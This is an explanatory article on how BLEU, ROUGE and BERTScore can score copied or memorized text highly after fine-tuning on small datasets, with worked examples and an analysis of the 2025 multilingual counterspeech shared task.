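# How BLEU, ROUGE and embedding similarity reward copied and memorized text after fine-tuning on small datasets

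## What do BLEU, ROUGE and embedding similarity measure?

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are automatic scores for computer-generated text. Each compares a program's output with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input, and gives a higher score the more similar the two are. Researchers use these scores for translations, summaries, image captions and many other kinds of text, mostly because human evaluation is slow and expensive.

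*The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation at COLING 2025* (Bonaldi, Vallecillo-Rodríguez et al., 2025) describes a typical use of these metrics. The organisers ran a shared task, a research competition in which teams work on the same data and are scored in the same way. The task was to write counterspeech, a civil reply that rebuts a hateful message. In one English example, the message demands laws against the practice of Judaism and comes with five "knowledge sentences" that a search program found in news and encyclopedia text. Only some of them are relevant. The reference reply repeats two of the five word for word, both about the protection of religious freedom, and adds a sentence written by the annotator. One team, RSSN, fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, on examples like this one, then gave it new messages with their knowledge sentences. BLEU, ROUGE-L and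 BERTScore were among the measures the organisers used to score how closely the replies resembled the references.

### BLEU

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) builds its score from n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. It starts with precision, the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. Repetition can inflate plain precision. If the output is the word "the" seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", every word of the output occurs in the reference, so precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so precision drops to 2/7.

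For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the clipped matches over all outputs first and divides afterwards:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{clipped n-gram matches, summed over all outputs}}{\text{number of n-grams in all outputs}}$$

This gives four precisions, for n = 1 to 4. They shrink fast as n grows, since long sequences match much less often than single words, and an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single words. BLEU takes the geometric mean instead. (Stopping at four gave the best agreement with English-speaking judges, though three and five did about as well.)

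Precision still has a hole in it, because very short outputs do too well. The two-word output "of the" gets perfect precision against a full-sentence reference that happens to contain "of the". The usual remedy would be recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, but with several references for each sentence recall goes wrong too: it favours an output that crams in every translator's synonym, such as "I always invariably perpetually do". So BLEU has a brevity penalty. Let c be the total length of the outputs and r the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length to the output:

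$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Outputs half as long as their references get a factor of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The full score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right)$$

BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100. In a separate abstract, Papineni (2002) wrote that the brevity penalty "prevents cheating", so the designers had gaming in mind. But neither clipping nor the penalty guards against copied text, which can have a normal length and normal word counts.

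### ROUGE

ROUGE turns the fraction over. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, wanted to know how much of a human summary a machine summary had covered, so ROUGE-N is n-gram recall. With one reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-gram matches between output and reference}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}$$

Recall alone rises with length. An output that contains the entire reference plus a page of other material scores 1. Lin's summaries had target lengths, from about 10 words to 400, which left little room for padding, but a language model without a length limit can raise its recall by writing more. According to lecture slides from Heidelberg University, precision was added to ROUGE-N later, which allows an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

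ROUGE-L drops the fixed n. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an output of n words:

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

The constant β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. At β = 1, they count equally. In the evaluations Lin designed the package for, β was so large that only recall mattered. Two papers that both report "ROUGE-L" may therefore be reporting different quantities. For summaries of several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every output sentence and pools the matched words. If one output sentence matches the first and second words of a five-word reference sentence, and another matches the first, third and fifth, the pooled recall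 is 4/5.

### One pair, scored by hand

In Lin's four-word example, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the output is "police kill the gunman".

BLEU-2 uses n-grams only up to n = 2. Three of the output's four words occur in the reference, so $p_1 = 3/4$. Of the output's three bigrams (2-grams), "police kill", "kill the" and "the gunman", only the last occurs in the reference, so $p_2 = 1/3$. The output and the reference are the same length, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the score is $\sqrt{3/4 \times 1/3} = 0.5$. For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is "police the gunman", which has three words. The output and the reference each have four, so recall, precision and F are all 3/4.

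Lin gives two further outputs for the same reference, and the same arithmetic covers them:

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 4/4 | 2/3 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The second output reverses who killed whom but gets the same BLEU-2 score as the first. The third is barely a sentence, yet it scores highest because it keeps "police killed" intact. ROUGE-L does better here, though it gives the last two outputs the same score. Ordinary BLEU, with n up to 4, gives all three outputs zero because none of them shares a three-word sequence with the reference, and a geometric mean with a zero in it is zero.

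### BERTScore and sentence embeddings

Overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE give no credit for saying the same thing in other words. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore compares embeddings instead of spellings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a neural network computes for a piece of text. BERT, the pretrained language model behind the name, produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and the vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan". The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

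$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore pairs every token of the reference with the most similar token of the output and averages those similarities to get recall. Precision runs the other way, from output to reference. If the reference has m tokens and the output n, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between reference token i and output token j:

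$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Zhang and colleagues call this matching greedy because it pairs each token with its closest match, even if that match is already paired with another token. It therefore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more, which clearly helped on image captions but only occasionally on translations.

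In theory a cosine can fall anywhere between −1 and 1. In practice BERTScore values crowd into a narrow band, which makes them hard to read. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by estimating a baseline b for each language and embedding model: they pair a million random sentences with other random sentences, score the pairs and take the average. The rescaled score is then

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

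and likewise for P and F. If b were 0.80, a raw 0.90 would become 0.50. The order of systems stays the same, so rescaling is purely for legibility, but a reader does need to know which of the two versions a paper prints.

A cruder embedding metric uses one vector for the whole text. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) averages BERT's token vectors into a single sentence vector. The network was trained on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. The cosine between two sentence vectors is the similarity score. Reimers and Gurevych designed the method for search and clustering. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT had to process every pair together, and about five seconds with sentence vectors. People now also use the cosine to grade generated text, which the method was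 not designed for.

A single cosine score doesn't separate precision from recall, so it can't show whether an output left something out or added something. The score also depends on which pairs the embedding model was trained to treat as similar. Reimers and Gurevych tested their method on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments count as similar only if they make the same claim for the same reasons. The smaller model's rank correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.74 when training included all three topics, but fell to 0.51 on a topic left out of training.

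### Purposes, references and levels

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for machine translation, where developers wanted to know every day whether a change had helped, but human evaluation could take weeks or months. They intended the score for a whole corpus, writing that BLEU "only needs to match human judgment when averaged over a test corpus". A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily if all the references read "economy of East Asia", even though its phrase is correct. Over hundreds of sentences, with references from several translators with different habits, such penalties should affect all systems about equally.

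They also expected more than one reference for each sentence. The number of references affects the score considerably, and the same human translator scored 0.3468 against four references but 0.2571 against two. When they tested a single reference, drawn at random from the four for each news story, their five systems kept the same order. They concluded that one reference may be enough if the corpus is big and the references "are not all from the same translator". A small dataset can easily fail both conditions. In the counterspeech data, a single annotator appears to have written all 596 English references.

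BLEU is usually computed against a single reference, according to *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018). Post's main complaint is that "BLEU" refers to several different scores. Different ways of splitting text into tokens changed one system's score by as much as 1.8 points out of 100, which is more than the improvement many papers report. Post's tool SacreBLEU standardizes these settings and prints them beside the score.

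BLEU is also no longer used only on whole corpora. *TensorBLEU* (2025) presents a fast implementation that scores each sentence separately while a model is still training. A single sentence can score zero, as in the hand-scored example. *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours* (Etemadi and Monperrus, 2020) studies commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes. The median message in its data has six words, counting the full stop, as in "Remove fonts from sysui package." Six words contain three 4-grams, and if none of them matches, unsmoothed BLEU is zero however good the rest is. Sentence-level versions avoid this with smoothing, which replaces the zero counts with small positive values, and the size of those values is one more setting to choose.

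Lin built ROUGE for the Document Understanding Conference, a US evaluation of summarisation systems, where even a simple large-scale manual evaluation would have taken more than 3,000 hours. When there are several references, ROUGE scores the output against each and keeps the highest score. Lin tested ROUGE on systems' average scores over many summaries. He also wrote that ROUGE-L can work reliably for single sentences, but he based this on an example about police and a gunman, which is thin support.

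BERTScore is intended for more uses than BLEU or ROUGE. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 363 translation and captioning systems, both sentence by sentence and as an average over each system's outputs. They also suggest using it during training, for instance to decide when to stop. When an output has several references, BERTScore keeps the highest score, as ROUGE does.

### Fine-tuning, loss and overfitting

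A language model learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Loss measures how poor those predictions are, and it is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Pretraining adjusts the weights on a vast body of general text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further on examples of one task, usually hundreds or thousands of them, according to Google's glossary of generative AI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of thousands to hundreds of thousands, so the counterspeech task is towards the small end.

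Developers divide such data into training, validation and test sets. They update the model's weights using only the training set, monitor the loss on the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and keep the test set aside for the final score. The counterspeech organisers split their 2,384 examples into 1,584 for training, 400 for validation and 400 for testing. The examples cover four languages, so an even division would leave 396 training examples in each.

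An epoch is one pass through the training set. In one run, *HelpSteer3* (2025) trained a text-rating model for one epoch, which took 94 steps of 128 examples each. It saved a copy of the model every ten steps and kept the one from step 80, which had the lowest validation loss. It stopped after one epoch because models of this kind tend to overfit. Overfitting means training until the loss on the training examples is very low while the loss on held-out examples rises, so the model gets better at predicting the texts it was trained on but worse at predicting new ones.

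An epoch over a few hundred examples is short, and developers often run many. Rising validation loss doesn't necessarily mean the model's writing has got worse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that during 16 epochs of fine-tuning, validation loss rose after the first epoch, but human raters still preferred the results of longer training.

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and rely on the prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes some, typically 10 to 100 in the experiments of Brown and colleagues. About half the counterspeech entries used fine-tuning, and most of the others used zero-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues worried that a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn patterns in that dataset that have little to do with the task, so its benchmark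 score "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task".

### Context copying and training-set reuse

Context copying is easy to confuse with memorization, because both produce text that somebody else wrote. In context copying, the output repeats passages from the input or from documents supplied with it. For example, a counterspeech model copies its context when its whole output is two knowledge sentences pasted together. This doesn't require fine-tuning, because a zero-shot model has the same sentences in its prompt.

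Training-set reuse is output that repeats text from the fine-tuning examples. It can happen without a language model, as in NNGen, a program that Etemadi and Monperrus examine. Given a code change, NNGen finds the five most similar changes in the training set by cosine similarity, picks the closest of them by BLEU, and returns that change's commit message unaltered. A neural network that had memorised the same message might produce the same string, and a reader who saw only the output couldn't tell whether it was retrieved or memorised.

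Comparing each output with its own input detects context copying, while detecting reuse of training text requires comparing the output with the whole training set. Bonaldi and colleagues report novelty, a measure of how far the generated text departs from the training data. A reply made entirely of knowledge sentences could look quite novel on that measure if those sentences were not in the training data. A comparison with the input would miss a stock reply that the model had memorised from training. The two tests also need different control baselines, which are trivial methods that show what score is possible without doing the task. The baseline for context copying returns the input unchanged, and the one for reuse returns the text of the nearest training example.

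Few-shot prompting makes it somewhat harder to distinguish copying from the prompt from reusing training text. If the worked examples in the prompt come from the training set, a model that repeats one is doing both, and both comparisons will flag it.

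## Why does copied or memorized text score well?

BLEU and ROUGE score copied text highly only when the reference contains the same words. This happens often in small datasets, partly because of how annotators write references and how developers split the data.

### References written from the supplied text

Annotators usually write references from a source text, such as an article to summarise, a document that answers a question or knowledge sentences for counterspeech. They borrow from it, sometimes in whole sentences, as in the reply about religious freedom. A model that copies the same sentences then matches the reference word for word.

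A model that picks the two useful sentences out of five has done part of the task. If it copies all five, recall stays high but precision drops. However, the model also gets full credit for wording it copied from its input, even if the annotator reused that wording out of haste and could have written something better.

### Phrases that recur across the dataset

A model that reuses training answers can score well even when it receives no context. Developers often collect a small dataset in one go, from a handful of writers, and split it at random. Each writer's habits then appear in both the training set and the test set, such as the same openings, the same way of giving a time or a price, and sometimes the same answer to nearly the same question. If a model reproduces a training answer, its output matches a test reference as closely as that training answer does. Nearest-neighbour programs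 such as NNGen depend on this resemblance between training and test answers.

A smaller dataset may not make this worse. A larger training set has more answers, so the closest one should be more similar to any given test reference. But small datasets tend to cover one topic and have one or two writers, and a model may train on them many times.

### Length and style

Fine-tuning also teaches a model what the references look like, including their length. Suppose the references have 20 words and a zero-shot model answers in 60. If 15 words of its answer match the reference in order, ROUGE-L recall is 15/20 and precision is 15/60, so F1 is 0.375. If the fine-tuned model produces the same 15 matching words in a 20-word answer, precision rises to 15/20 and F1 doubles to 0.75.

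The gain in score from cutting a 60-word answer to 20 words would be just as large if the 40 missing words had been useful warnings. Sometimes the shorter answer is better, such as when a visitor asks about opening hours.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that longer outputs tend to score better, but with F1, padding lowers precision. An answer about as long as the reference is therefore more likely to score well, and fine-tuning trains the model to write answers of that length.

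F1 can also overrate short outputs. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts in controlled ways and checked whether the scores fell. When they cut words off the end of news summaries, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore's F1 did not fall steadily as the cuts got deeper. BERTScore's precision rose as the summaries got shorter, which cancelled out the loss of recall. They guess that this happens because different summaries of the same article agree mostly at the beginning. On single-sentence translations, cutting words lowered the scores on every metric they tried.

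### Why unbroken runs matter

BLEU rewards copying more than the number of shared words would suggest, because copied words come in unbroken runs. A run of k matching words contains k − n + 1 matching n-grams, since an n-gram can start at any word in the run except the last n − 1. A run of three words therefore contains no 4-grams, a run of four contains one, and a run of 14 contains 11.

Take an output and a reference of 20 words each that share 15 words in the same order, with no word repeated. The 15 words may form a single run, or the output may differ from the reference at every fourth word, which leaves 75% of the single words matched but no run longer than three:

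| Where the 15 matches fall | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken run | 15/20 | 14/19 | 13/18 | 12/17 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Every fourth word changed | 15/20 | 10/19 | 5/18 | 0/17 | 0 | 0.75 |

Smoothing replaces the zero with a small positive value. One common method counts the first zero as half a match and the next as a quarter of a match, which here makes $p_4$ equal to 0.5/17 and raises BLEU to 0.24, still a third of the unbroken run's score. Copying also raises ROUGE-L, since a copy keeps the words in order, but ROUGE-L gives both outputs the same score because it allows gaps between matching words.

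Stock phrases raise the score in the same way. If a 20-word answer shares its first 12 words with a 20-word reference and nothing after that, the 1- to 4-gram precisions are 12/20, 11/19, 10/18 and 9/17. BLEU is then 0.57, even though the other eight words could contain all the information the user wanted.

A wrong fact also lowers the score only slightly. Changing one word in the middle of a long matching run removes one matching word, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, whether the new word is a wrong date or a harmless synonym.

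BLEU pools matches over the whole test set, so a few copied outputs can raise the score for the entire set. Ten 20-word outputs contain 170 4-grams. If nine are paraphrases with no matching 4-grams and the tenth reproduces its reference exactly, the 4-gram precision $p_4$ is 17/170, or 0.10, which keeps the BLEU score for the whole set above zero.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a town library fine-tunes a model on a few hundred questions from visitors. One test question asks about weekday opening hours, and the model receives this passage with it:

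> The town library opens at nine in the morning and closes at six in the evening from Monday to Friday.

A librarian has edited the passage lightly to make the reference:

> The library opens at nine in the morning and closes at six in the evening on weekdays.

Here are three possible outputs:

- **Copy:** the passage, word for word.
- **Paraphrase:** "On weekdays, you can visit the library between 9 am and 6 pm."
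- **Stock answer:** "The library opens at ten in the morning and closes at six in the evening on weekdays." The model has memorised this from a training example about another branch. The opening time is wrong.

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the reference has 17 words, the copy 20, the paraphrase 13 and the stock answer 17.

The copy shares a run of 14 words with the reference, from "library" to "evening", plus the "the" at the start. The run supplies 13 bigrams, 12 trigrams and 11 4-grams. The copy is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty:

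$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{15}{20} \times \tfrac{13}{19} \times \tfrac{12}{18} \times \tfrac{11}{17}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.69$$

The stock answer differs from the reference in one word, so it loses one, two, three and four n-grams of the respective lengths:

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{16}{17} \times \tfrac{14}{16} \times \tfrac{12}{15} \times \tfrac{10}{14}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.83$$

The paraphrase shares five words with the reference ("on", "weekdays", "the", "library", "and") and two bigrams. It has no matching trigram or 4-gram, so plain BLEU is zero. With the smoothing described above and a brevity penalty of $e^{1-17/13} \approx 0.74$:

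$$\text{BLEU} = 0.74 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{13} \times \tfrac{2}{12} \times \tfrac{0.5}{11} \times \tfrac{0.25}{10}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.07$$

For ROUGE-L with β = 1, F1 is twice the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the combined length of the two texts. The subsequences have 15, 3 and 16 words (the paraphrase's is "the library and").

| Output | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
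| Copy | yes | 0.69 | 30/37 = 0.81 |
| Paraphrase | yes | 0 (0.07 smoothed) | 6/30 = 0.20 |
| Stock answer | no | 0.83 | 32/34 = 0.94 |

The only wrong answer ranks first. The example was designed to show this, and the paraphrase has a lower ROUGE-L score partly because it writes the times in figures. With "nine" and "six" spelled out, its ROUGE-L rises to 0.33, but its smoothed BLEU stays at 0.07.

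### Do embedding metrics escape the problem?

Embedding-based metrics can partly recognize the same meaning in different words. BERTScore, for example, can give credit for "9 am" where the reference has "nine in the morning". When Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by score, BERTScore handled synonyms and changed word order better than sentence-level BLEU, but they noted that it has difficulty detecting factual errors. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) reports an easy test of sentence embeddings, in which short snippets of text were closer to a paraphrase than to an unrelated snippet in 77 of 78 cases.

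However, the stock answer is related text. To rank the library outputs correctly, a metric must score a correct answer in different words higher than a wrong answer that reuses the reference's wording.

Hanna and Bojar (2021) ran a similar test in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*. For each German sentence, they had a faulty machine translation, an editor's corrected version of it, and an independent English translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore ranked the corrected version above the faulty one in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error. They then made the corrected version the reference, so the faulty translation was now the text that the reference had been edited from. For most types of error, BERTScore ranked the independent translation above the faulty one in only 44% to 50% of cases, no better than chance, though it did so in 73%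 of cases when the error was untranslated words. BLEU ranked the independent translation higher in less than 13% of cases for every type of error.

When an annotator writes the reference answer by lightly editing a source passage, a copy of that passage also becomes very hard to outscore, even with a correct answer and even if the passage contains errors.

BERTScore was more accurate on sentences with more errors. It also did well in a separate test on essays by learners of English, giving lower average scores to sentences with more mistakes left in them. But even sentences with five mistakes averaged 0.81 when compared with another annotator's correction of the same sentence, while pairs of correct, independently worded translations in the German data averaged only 0.59. These scores come from different datasets, so the gap is only suggestive. Hanna and Bojar attribute the gap to style,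 since edits of the same sentence resemble each other.

*Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (Kaster, Zhao and Eger, 2021) used a linear regression to predict a metric's score from word overlap, two grammatical measures and human ratings of meaning, all on a common scale. For BERTScore on translations, the weight on word overlap was 0.61 and the weight on meaning was 0.27. For Sentence-BERT's cosine similarity, meaning had the larger weight, at 0.37 compared with 0.22 for overlap.

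They also tested whether the metrics prefer paraphrases or scrambled sentences. For example, they scrambled "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California" by swapping "lobster" and "dive". The metrics clearly favoured the scrambled versions over paraphrases by professional translators, which shared only about half their words with the originals. In a second set of 100 sentences, where the paraphrases also shared most of their words with the originals, the metrics slightly favoured the paraphrases. It seems that meaning can determine which of two candidates scores higher when their wording is about equally close to the reference, but a large difference in wording outweighs it.

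*ACES* (2022) reports a similar pattern for translation metrics in general. As wrong translations shared more words with the reference, metrics that use a reference lost accuracy much faster than those that compare the translation only with its source.

Newer embedding models still have this weakness. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested two models trained specifically to judge similarity, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. Both were nearly perfect when the misleading sentence named a different person, but did much worse when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as "open pizza boxes" to "closed pizza boxes". The library's wrong opening time is the same kind of change.

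Rizwan and colleagues also asked a language model for texts that reuse a news article's words but are about something else. BERTScore rated these texts at least as high as the human-written summary for 64% of 500 articles. BERTScore evidently compared both with the article rather than with a reference summary, so the figure doesn't apply directly to ordinary scoring. But it suggests that when references stay close to the source, reusing the source's vocabulary is enough to get much of the score.

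### Negation and numbers

Reversing the meaning of a text usually lowers BERTScore, but only slightly. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) kept each translation fixed and altered its reference, using 705 text segments in each of three language pairs. Adding or removing a negation raised BERTScore in only 5% of segments, but the average drop was just 0.011. Typos spread over 30% to 90% of the reference lowered the score by 0.094, although they left the meaning intact. BERTScore also passed a negation test by He and colleagues, but they only required the average score to fall as they negated more sentences.

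Numbers are harder to distinguish with embedding similarity. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a BERTScore of 0.97 between "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20%. In another example, a rise of 4% scores as more similar to a rise of 40% than to one of 3.56%. They attribute this to BERT's tokenizer, which splits "3.56" into three tokens but keeps "4" and "40" as single tokens that look alike.

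Huang and colleagues altered the numbers in many financial sentences and tested whether BERTScore ranked the nearest altered number above the farthest one. It did so 92% of the time when the changes were random and 83% of the time when they followed fixed rules, such as adding a zero, so the metric does respond to the size of the change. When they compared pairs built from different sentences, accuracy on the rule-based changes fell to 48%, about chance. That test is harder than choosing between two answers to one question, but it is relevant to averages over a test set, which require the scores for wrong figures to be comparable across answers.

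Averaging makes any single error small. If 16 of the stock answer's 17 tokens matched perfectly and "ten" matched "nine" with a cosine of only 0.5, BERTScore would still be 16.5/17, or 0.97. (This is a slight simplification, because the wrong word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours.)

Whole-text embedding scores can also be hard to interpret because they fall in a narrow, high range. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), the answers of four language models all had cosine similarities of 99.1% to 99.5% with the reference summaries. Yet a test of whether one text logically follows from the other found that it did for only 3.4% to 9.0% of answers. Most of the rest neither followed from the reference nor contradicted it, and such answers may still be good. The paper interprets the high cosines as evidence of skilled paraphrasing, but they would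 look the same if the embedding gave nearly any text on the topic about 99%. Scoring each reference against the answer to a different question would be a useful control.

### How far do rescaling and extra references help?

Rescaling, which defenders of these metrics can offer as a fix for the narrow range of scores, keeps outputs in the same order, so a wrong answer that scored above a correct one stays above it. With a baseline of 0.80, for example, the 0.97 for "2%" and "20%" becomes 0.85. Hanna and Bojar used rescaling throughout and still got results close to chance. Defenders can also argue that using several references deals with the paraphrase.

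Extra references can change the order. Suppose a second librarian writes "You can visit the library from 9 am to 6 pm, Monday to Friday." This reference favors the paraphrase about as much as one could without repeating it. The paraphrase's BLEU rises from 0.07 to 0.38, with no need for smoothing, and its ROUGE-L rises from 0.20 to 0.67. The copy's BLEU also rises, from 0.69 to 0.77, because "Monday to Friday" now matches. The stock answer's BLEU stays at 0.83, still the highest.

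Adding a reference never removes a match, so it can't lower the score of a copied or memorized answer, apart from small changes in BLEU's brevity penalty. Extra references help only by raising the scores of genuine paraphrases, and only if annotators write the references in their own words. If five annotators all edit the same passage, all five references will contain the same long run of words.

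He et al. collected ten additional summaries per article, then scored the entire article against them as if it were a summary. Its BERTScore recall was 0.332, higher than the 0.266 for a human-written summary. Its precision was much lower, at −0.177 against 0.181 (rescaled scores can be negative), so its F1 was only 0.065, compared with 0.223 for the human summary. F1 therefore catches a model that copies the whole article, but only because the article is much longer than a summary, so it doesn't offer the same protection against a model that copies two well-chosen sentences.

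## What happened in the 2025 counterspeech shared task?

The counterspeech shared task used data in which copying two well-chosen sentences raises overlap scores. The entry with the highest overlap scores in English consisted largely of knowledge sentences pasted together. The official ranking came from an LLM judge, a language model that compares two replies and picks the better one. In that ranking, the entry placed behind twelve others and the human references.

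### How the annotator wrote the references

The hateful messages came from an older English dataset. For each message, the search program fetched 25 articles, split them into sentences and kept the five sentences with the highest ROUGE-L scores, so the annotator saw only sentences already selected for word overlap.

According to Bonaldi and colleagues, the annotator was to drop a message if none of its five sentences helped. Otherwise they wrote the reply from the relevant sentences, adapting them if necessary. The annotator wrote 17.5 replies an hour, or one about every three and a half minutes, which leaves little time for more than light editing.

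The organisers machine-translated the 596 English items into Spanish, Italian and Basque, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each language has 100 test items.

One participant, Russo (2025, *TrenTeam at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*), measured how much the references borrow by computing ROUGE-L between each reference and its knowledge sentences. Russo counted a sentence as used if its best score exceeded 35%. At that threshold, every message in the training set used at least one knowledge sentence, and the average was two.

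### Opposite rankings

The organisers used JudgeLM, which was trained on evaluations written by GPT-4, for English, Spanish and Italian, and trained a separate judge for Basque. In each comparison, the judge is given a hateful message and two replies, but no reference reply. The organisers chose this method because earlier work had found that it agreed with people more than traditional metrics did.

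English had 28 entries, and the organisers added the human references as a 29th. Each of the 29 met the other 28 on all 100 test messages, so the judge score is the number of comparisons won out of 2,800, with ties evidently counting as half. These are nine of the 29, with the similarity scores multiplied by 100:

| Entry | Method | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore | Judge score | Won | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
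| MilaNLP run 3 | zero-shot Mistral 7B | 19.0 | 4.9 | 70.8 | 2523 | 90% | 85 |
| NLP@IIMAS run 2 | zero-shot language model | 14.7 | 2.0 | 68.8 | 2498.5 | 89% | 74 |
| CODEOFCONDUCT run 3 | several models, guided by the judge | 16.2 | 2.9 | 69.1 | 2394.5 | 86% | 88 |
| HuaweiTSC run 1 | few-shot GPT-4o-mini | 40.4 | 27.2 | 78.2 | 1635 | 58% | 38 |
| Human reference | | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1175.5 | 42% | 33 |
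| TrenTeam run 2 | fine-tuned Llama 8B | 53.9 | 48.3 | 83.4 | 1145.5 | 41% | 36 |
| NLP@IIMAS run 1 | fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 48.8 | 41.2 | 80.8 | 704 | 25% | 30 |
| RSSN run 1 | fine-tuned T5 | 46.3 | 35.7 | 78.8 | 681.5 | 24% | 41 |
| bhavanark run 1 | fine-tuned GPT-2, no knowledge sentences | 14.0 | 1.7 | 67.1 | 301.5 | 11% | 54 |

The separation is complete. Eleven English entries came from models that nobody had fine-tuned to write counterspeech, and they took the first eleven places.

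TrenTeam had the highest ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore in all four languages but officially won none of them. MilaNLP won English, Italian and Spanish, though its winning English entry ranked 20th out of 28 on both ROUGE-L and BLEU. CODEOFCONDUCT won Basque with an entry that ranked second to last on BERTScore.

MilaNLP's win in English was close to a tie. The gap between first and second place was 24.5 points, while the judge scores of MilaNLP's own runs 1 and 2 were 31 points apart. Those runs differ only in whether the team translated the replies from English, which doesn't affect the English entries. Noise of that size is far too small to explain the gap of almost 1,400 points between MilaNLP and TrenTeam.

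Averaged over all languages, the organisers report a ROUGE-L of 0.382 for fine-tuned systems and 0.252 for the others, and judge scores of 785 and 1738. These averages contain a slip. The organisers describe TrenTeam's run 2 as a fine-tuned reranker (a model that sorts the knowledge sentences by relevance) followed by zero-shot generation, and they count runs 2 and 3 as not fine-tuned. Russo reports fine-tuning the text generator as well, for three epochs, in both approaches. Moving the two runs into the right group changes the English averages as follows:

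| English average | Fine-tuned | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, as published | 0.447 | 0.277 |
| ROUGE-L, corrected | 0.458 | 0.231 |
| Judge score, as published | 820 | 2066 |
| Judge score, corrected | 852 | 2247 |

The correction makes both gaps wider.

Across the fine-tuned group's 16 English entries, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and judge score is about 0.49. It falls to about 0.24 without two weak models that are at the bottom on both measures. So ROUGE-L could identify a broken model here, but it was of little use for choosing among the working ones.

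### What the pasted replies look like

Bonaldi and colleagues read 100 test instances and compared the replies of the BERTScore winner with those of the judge's winner. In English, the BERTScore winner, TrenTeam, combined knowledge sentences without rephrasing them. Its replies matched the references well but seemed disjointed. MilaNLP, the judge's winner, drew on the same knowledge but reworded it. The organisers saw the same pattern in the other languages, though they call their review preliminary.

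One of their examples is a message repeating the conspiracy theory that Jews control Hollywood and the media. The reference reply is a knowledge sentence about how Jews in the early film industry wanted to assimilate, without its opening "But", plus a question about what their religion has to do with any alleged control. TrenTeam's reply is the same sentence with the "But" left in, followed by another knowledge sentence, a fragment about Judaism in Hollywood being "always sotto voce", which makes no sense as an answer to the message.

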